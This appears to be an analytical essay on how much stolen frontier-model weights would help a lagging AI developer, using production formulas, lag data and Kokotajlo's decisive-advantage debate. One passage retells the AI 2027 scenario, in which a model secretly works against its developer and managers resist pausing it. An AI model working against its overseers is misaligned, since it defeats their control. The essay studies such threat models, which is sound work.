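Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written what they were marking. They may also have preferred their own approach. But when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried one of the same questions in the company's own harness, it went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Conference reviewing is not a reliable alternative, since NeurIPS found in its tests that two committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. Both models have since been overtaken, which is a stronger reason for caution, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the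 test with newer ones.

The pattern makes sense, because practice against a score can teach only what a program can check, such as whether code runs. No program can determine whether a research question has been answered well enough, or whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea or a bad experiment. The weapons designers needed this kind of judgement to decide when to trust their programs, and in mid-2026 it was still mostly missing from the weights. Stealing a model of that generation would have given a follower the equivalent of thousands of competent engineers but no one to lead them. This would have helped most if the follower already had good research leaders but too few people to carry out their ideas.

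### Whether a stolen model would know the leader's secrets

A model learns to do research largely from public papers and code, and from practice on graded tasks. It would not normally know how its own developer trained it. But Banerjee points out that if OpenAI trained a model on its internal documents, the weights would contain the trade secrets in those documents, and anyone who stole the weights could get the secrets by asking the model. One reader of his post doubted that current models know such things.

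Developers still have a reason to train agents on their internal documents and logs. An agent that knows which experiments the company has already tried will waste less time, and training on logs of staff correcting agents would give it some of the judgement it lacks. But this would also put that know-how in one file, the model's weights, when compartments are supposed to keep it separate. A developer can avoid this by keeping the internal documents outside the weights and letting the agent look them up through its harness, but then the agent has to find and read the right document each time, and it learns nothing that the documents leave out.

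### Five times the labour on the same chips

Suppose the follower steals a model that is good at research and runs enough copies to do five times as much research work as before. Its research output will probably rise by less than five times, because ideas have to be tested, and testing takes chips. Economists often describe this kind of situation with the formula

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

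where *Y* is research output, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is research labour, whether people or agents do it. All three are measured as multiples of their level before the theft, so they start at 1. The number *a* is the weight of compute in the research, here 0.5.

The important number is ρ, which describes how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is 1, the two are interchangeable, and a clever enough researcher can always make up for a missing chip. As ρ falls, each becomes harder to do without. When ρ is extremely negative, research needs them in fixed proportions, so adding one without the other doesn't help.

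With five times the labour and the same compute, output at ρ = 1 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5, or 3 times what it was. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes *K*^0.5 × *L*^0.5, which gives √5, or about 2.24. At ρ = −1 it gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/5), or about 1.67. In that case, however many more agents the follower added, its output would stay below 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2 times the original, because it wouldn't have enough chips to test all the new ideas.

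The agents also need chips, which the follower may have to take from its experiments. The last column of the table shows the case where it moves half of its experiment chips to the agents.

| ρ | Five times the labour, same compute for experiments | Most that unlimited labour could give | Five times the labour, half the compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | No limit | 2.75 |
| 0.6 | 2.7 | No limit | 2.3 |
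| Close to 0 | 2.24 | No limit | 1.58 |
| −1 | 1.67 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Extremely negative | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If compute is hard to replace, a follower that moves too many chips to its stolen agents ends up doing less research than it did before the theft. A sensible company would stop well before that point. The basic estimate is that 30,000 agents need about 1,000 chips, which is 2% of the research chips at a company with 50,000 but half of those at a company with 2,000.

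The gains also depend on *a*. If a developer divides its budget sensibly, compute's share of research spending before the theft is a fair estimate of *a*. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would make *a* about two-thirds. The gains from five times the labour then fall to 2.33, 1.71 and 1.36 for ρ of 1, 0 and −1, and the ceiling at ρ = −1 falls to 1.5.

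The formula also treats labour as a single quantity, so that enough mediocre researchers equal one brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this would let some number of first-year students outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Kirgis and colleagues' results support the objection, because their agents stopped early with time and money to spare, so more of either would not obviously have helped. If the stolen model is good at engineering but poor at judging experiments, the gain is lower than the table's estimate and depends on how many people the follower employs who can judge them well.

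Tadepalli's own model takes this into account by dividing research into tasks, some of which only people can do. If AI does a share α of the tasks, then however many agents there are, research output can rise at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times, where σ measures how far extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, σ is 0. Taking Anthropic's 26% for α, the limit is then 1.35 times. With Tadepalli's preferred value for σ, 0.61, it is about 2.2 times. Tasks that Claude "leads" still need supervision, so 26% overstates what agents can do alone, although they also help with most of the rest. This limit comes from the shortage of people and would apply even if the follower had unlimited chips.

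### How well labour replaces compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure ρ for the developers themselves. They collected data on wages, staff numbers and compute prices, and estimates of compute use, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If developers responded by switching heavily to compute, that suggests compute and researchers can replace each other. If they kept the two in roughly the same proportion, that suggests they need both.

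They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Their estimate was 2.58, so ρ is about 0.6 and the follower in the example gets 2.7 times its original output.

But leading models also grew much larger over that period, so a serious experiment needed far more compute in 2024 than in 2014. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of near-full-size experiments a developer could run instead of the raw amount of compute. The cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. The new estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, so the follower in the example would gain nothing from the theft.

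So the same data support anything from no gain to nearly three times, depending on whether the useful measure is compute or full-size experiments. Developers learn a lot from small experiments, which favours the higher estimate. But the figures from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some techniques only prove useful in large models, which favours the lower one.

The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that year in which final training runs took only 10% of the compute for research and development, and experiments took the rest. The two figures may count different things as research. Whitfill and Wu say that the result for full-size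 experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

Both also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which came out a year later and calls their findings inconclusive. Tadepalli's 0.61 does not resolve the question, because it describes how research tasks substitute for one another and comes from an existing model of the economy. His model leaves out compute for experiments, which he says could be one of the biggest obstacles.

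### What a better model adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues study how much research speeds up when the model improves. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each extra point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their calculation, doubling the research effort doubles the efficiency of the algorithms, and tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. At 9%, each improvement leads to another only about 0.6 times as large, so the acceleration dies away. But they think the figure has been rising and do not rule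 out it passing 15% soon. The acceleration sustained itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which put more weight on how quickly models become cheaper to run, but he warns that the 49% is not a probability.

The 9% figure also gives a rough estimate of what a thief would gain. Algorithms have been improving about threefold a year and training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, which together add about 17 points annually. Stealing a model six months ahead of its own would therefore give a follower about 8.5 points and roughly double its research productivity (1.09^8.5 ≈ 2.1).

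That is probably too generous. The engineers were describing their own work, so the doubling may apply only to labour. Doubling labour in the formula, with *a* at 0.5 and compute unchanged, multiplies output by between 1.33 (at ρ = −1) and 1.5 (at ρ = 1). The follower's own staff would still have to supply the research judgement and the skill to run the agents cheaply. In Tadepalli's model, giving AI more kinds of task without making it cheaper to run only spreads the same chips over more work. Stealing the weights would let the follower's AI do more kinds of task, but some of the techniques for running it cheaply are insights that the leader keeps outside the weights.

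Leading developers could narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen teams more compute or more AI labour and comparing their progress. An easier option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

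## What copying does to a technological lead

On the day of a theft, the follower has the same model as the leader, but the gap reopens as the leader keeps working. How fast it reopens depends on how soon the follower can use the copy and how quickly it can improve the copy. The arithmetic below illustrates this with invented inputs and is not a forecast.

### The gap after a theft

Suppose the copy comes into use *d* months after the theft. The leader has kept working in the meantime, so the follower starts *d* months behind. From then on it improves its models at *r* times the leader's speed, which means it loses 1 − *r* months every month. After *t* months of using the copy, the gap in months is

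*d* + (1 − *r*)*t*

If the delay is one month and the follower works at half the leader's speed, the gap after ten months is 1 + 0.5 × 10, or 6 months. A follower that was six months behind before the theft is then six months behind again.

| Follower's speed, compared with the leader's | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 3.4 |
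| 95% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 120% | Ahead by 0.2 | Ahead by 1.4 |

A slow follower's gap soon depends much more on its speed than on the copying delay. The SGLang team took about nine weeks to get near DeepSeek's efficiency, so the delay might be two months instead of one, but that adds only one month to each gap in the table.

A thief who could break in every six months would do much better. With the same delay and half the leader's speed, the gap would grow from 1 month to 4 before the next copy brought it back to 1.

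### What the copy adds to the follower's speed

If the copied model is good for customers but no help with research, the follower carries on at its old speed. If the weights hold research skill, *r* goes up. To see by how much, split it into two parts:

*r* = *k* × *m*

Here *k* is the speed the follower would have, relative to the leader, if both used the same AI. It depends on chips, staff and know-how. The variable *m* is the handicap of working with a weaker model, and it equals 1 when the models are equally good.

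Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a leader 8 points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index gets about twice as much from each researcher. In the production formula, this doubling raises output by roughly a third to a half, so *m* is about 0.7. If *k* is also 0.7, the follower works at about half the leader's speed before the theft and at about 70% of that speed once it has the copy.

The gain wears off as the leader moves on to better models. If *m* falls steadily as the gap grows, the gap after ten months is about 5 months instead of 6, so the research skill in the weights gains the thief about one month. The gain would be larger if AI did a larger share of research, but it would also wear off faster, because each improvement the leader made would matter more.

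The copy can bring *m* back to 1, but it doesn't fix a shortage of chips. The follower can overtake the leader only if *k* is above 1 or the leader slows down. A government might get *k* above 1 by merging its companies' chips and researchers.

Stealing a model's weights closes most of the gap once, while distillation and stolen techniques raise the follower's speed for as long as the copying continues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think stolen insights could save a rival years of work. They also note that a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into it, in which case stealing them would also raise *k* a little.

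### How far behind followers have been

Nobody can observe *r* directly, but several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI found an average lag of 3 months, or about 7 points on its index, between January 2023 and October 2025. Its figures for the period since January 2026 are 4 months and 8 points. If the lag really grew by one month in the nearly two years between the midpoints of these periods, the best open developers were progressing at about 95% of the leaders' speed.

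The lag varies with the skill. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of following IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind, but only on cyber tasks.

The size of the lag also depends on how people measure it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on an index from Artificial Analysis. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. The 3.4 months measures how long ago the leaders reached GLM-5.2's score, and an open model could take longer than that to reach 60. Epoch AI's two figures, a four-month lag and an 8-point gap, raise the same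 difficulty. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but those models came out more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate how far behind the followers are.

Political estimates differ even more. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put America's lead over China at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it. These claims can be closer than they sound, because when test scores are rising slowly, a gap of a few points may represent many months of work.

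These lags don't measure how much of the followers' progress came from copying. A team four months behind might have worked everything out for itself, read the leaders' papers, or trained its model on the leading models' answers, and no one could tell which from the model's score.

Comparing open models with closed ones is also a poor substitute for comparing China with America, because OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models, and Alibaba sells access to some of its Qwen models without releasing the weights. Comparing release dates also misses part of the lead, since a company may use a model internally for months before selling it.

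One possible test is whether the lag grows when the leaders cut distillers off. It grew by a month around the time that Anthropic and OpenAI began complaining in public. But the alleged distillation evidently continued, because the American agencies accused Moonshot of using Fable 5, which came out later. A change that small could also come from the choice of models or test.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are more suggestive. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 after a training run of about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August with roughly eleven times as much compute. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so the nearly six months between the two models should explain a factor of about 1.7, and Kimi's lower score another 1.3, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained.

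Distillation, better methods at Moonshot, or a wasteful training run at OpenAI might explain it. Epoch AI also marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, and if that estimate is several times too high, there is little to explain.

### How long a stolen model stays the best

Epoch AI has also found that the top model keeps its place for a median of about seven weeks. In its scores for early 2026, the top model changed on 5 February, 19 February, 5 March and 23 April. A thief who stole the top model on its release day and needed a month to set it up would typically have about three weeks to use it before another model overtook it.

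A model that loses first place is only slightly behind the new leader, though. The new leaders in that period beat the old ones by between 0.7 and 1.7 points, while the uncertainty range for each score was about ten points wide, so some of those changes at the top may have been chance. Even if the scores are exact, the leading models gain only about 2 points in seven weeks, and the stolen model would still be well ahead of anything the thief could download.

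That advantage lasts longer, but it also ends. If open models take about four months to catch up and the thief needs a month to set up, the thief has about three months with something that is not available for free. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but he doubts they are worth much if open models are only a couple of months behind.

The stolen file stays useful longer if the model is unreleased, because rivals have not had the chance to distil it. It also stays useful longer for purposes that don't depend on being ahead. A model that can find a weakness in a hospital's computers can still find it after a better model comes out, unless someone has fixed the weakness.

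### Whether a few months can be decisive

How much copying matters depends on what a lead of a few months is worth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this question prominent in *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses whether the front-runner in AI could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, one large enough to dominate the world completely. He argued that the answer depends on how fast the final stretch of progress is compared with how fast techniques spread. If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few days, a rival several months behind would not have begun that stretch before the leader finished it, but if the same progress took decades, rivals would have time to copy it.

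Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a leader might gain such an advantage even if progress is gradual. He started from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier, as with Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. If everything goes 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead would shrink to between 0.3 and 3 years, and he thought leads of that size were fairly common in technology.

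Kokotajlo argued that a single project could gain a decisive advantage even if, as critics usually object, it can't out-invent everyone else combined. Every project can use the ideas that others publish, so a leader that also keeps its own ideas secret has more to work with than anyone else. He put the chance that a single project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

He later withdrew the central step of his argument, writing in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the lead is three years. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 300 a year and the lead shrinks to less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would have to find and hide ten times as many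 ideas.

Kokotajlo compares a technological lead to the gap between two cars speeding up as they join a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. Published research is like a wind that pushes both cars, and if it provides most of the acceleration, the lead in seconds shrinks. He still thought one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the important research itself.

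A reader then asked whether the power to dominate others should depend on the lead in ideas instead of time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was crude. If the lead in ideas is what matters, faster progress does not weaken the leader, but theft takes away more of its advantage when progress is fast, because each month's lead contains more ideas.

Kokotajlo also claimed in 2019 that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, noting that the Soviet Union had spies in the American bomb project but still needed four more years. But the Soviets spent some of that time recreating tacit skills, whereas copying an AI model's weights copies its skills at once, so the example is weaker evidence about AI than about bombs.

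### The theft in *AI 2027*

Six years later, Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a theft succeeds. It describes a fictional American leader, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and his coauthors call the scenario their best guess, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises, but present it as one possible future among many.

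In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's compute for AI. Chinese leaders think they may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, since OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. They have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. Waiting is tempting because, by the lead formula, a follower working at half the leader's speed would be three months closer to the leader from then on if it stole the weights six months later. But OpenBrain might be too well protected by then.

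In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies wait until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of algorithmic research at OpenBrain, the leading American lab. Using an insider's access, they copy about 4% of the model's weights from each of some 25 servers in less than two hours. By August the Chinese lab DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but it is progressing at half the speed, mainly because it has less compute, and AI 2027 projects that the gap will grow.

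These numbers are not quite consistent if DeepCent worked at half of OpenBrain's speed throughout. With a delay of one month and five months of use, the gap in August would be 3.5 months. For the gap to be two months, DeepCent must have averaged about 80% of OpenBrain's speed. The scenario accounts for this higher speed, because a spy was still passing on OpenBrain's techniques until the summer, which helped DeepCent keep up after the theft of the weights had closed the gap.

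Two months is also a bigger lead than it sounds. AI speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms 10 times in June and 25 times by August. At those speeds, two months of work produces as much progress as 20 to 50 months without AI. If Kokotajlo's reader was right that ideas matter more than time, OpenBrain is further ahead than it was before the theft.

The shorter lead still makes it harder for OpenBrain to stop. In September its safety team finds signs that its newest model is working against the company, and wants to take the model out of use. Managers object that DeepCent is only two months behind, so OpenBrain would lose first place if it paused for longer.

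So far, AI progress has been slower than in the scenario, and the race has been closer. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress went at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, which matters here because that speed-up determines how much a stolen model adds to *r*. The scenario put OpenBrain's competitors 3 to 9 months behind it, but the paper estimates that the real gap between the top American companies was 0 to 2 months.

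The grading covers only 2025, so it doesn't test the scenario's prediction of a theft. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches RAND's security level 3 by mid-2026. This is close to the Financial Times's report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level in December.

A thief has more useful targets when the leading companies are close together. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario, has three American companies, with OpenBrain about a month ahead and Chinese spies in all of them. DeepCent steals from OpenBrain, but it could have stolen from whichever of the other two had weaker security and lost only about a month. If each company's weights had an independent 20% chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 49%. One careful company therefore can't protect the American lead over China if its rivals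 are careless.

### Who gains more from copies

There is an argument that easy copying helps the leader more than the follower, because the leader can copy its own model too. The leader has the file first, knows how to run it, and pays only for the chips. If AI agents can do research, the company with the most chips gets the largest research staff, and those agents can be working on the next model while a thief is still setting up the stolen one.

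The leader can also keep its best model to itself. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3 internally and sells the public a cheaper, weaker version, so competitors can distil only the weaker one. Banerjee expects that if a thief tried to sell access to a stolen model the leader had held back, the leader would respond by releasing its best model.

More copies bring diminishing returns, even in the AI 2027 scenario. The leading company, OpenBrain, runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times as fast as a person. Yet its progress on algorithms speeds up only fourfold, because experiments still need chips and the company has to decide which experiments to run. A follower's first few thousand agents therefore add more to its progress than the leader's last hundred thousand add to the leader's.

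This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because a follower with fewer chips also has fewer for experiments. In the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and DeepCent has 10%, and DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's speed. The American government also has a plan to give OpenBrain other companies' data centres, which would raise its share to 50%. If speed stayed in proportion to compute, DeepCent would drop to a fifth of OpenBrain's speed.

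The measured lags are hard to reconcile with so strict a proportion. America had about five times as much known supercomputing power as China in early 2025, yet the best open models, most of them now Chinese, have improved at roughly 95% of the leaders' speed. Either chips matter less than the scenario assumes, or followers have made up for the shortage by learning from the leaders, through published papers as well as distillation. If followers have relied on such learning, a leader that stopped publishing and selling its best work could pull away.

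A company that keeps its best model secret gives up the revenue from selling it and, as Kokotajlo notes, risks being outcompeted. In 2019 he thought investors would accept the lost revenue for years, since DeepMind had stayed open while losing its parent company money. An unreleased model that speeds up research is also the one most worth stealing, as Banerjee points out, so a company that hides its best work needs better security than one that sells it.

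Anthropic thinks the lead could grow if governments stopped the copying. In an essay about American and Chinese AI in 2028, it argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by blocking distillation and enforcing export controls on chips. Anthropic would benefit from both policies.

By the formula, if the lag starts at four months, followers would have to slow to two-thirds of the leaders' speed for the lead to reach 12 months after two years, and to one-sixth for it to reach 24 months. For followers starting at 95% of the leaders' speed, distillation and evaded chip controls would have to account for nearly a third of their speed for stopping both to produce even the 12-month lead.
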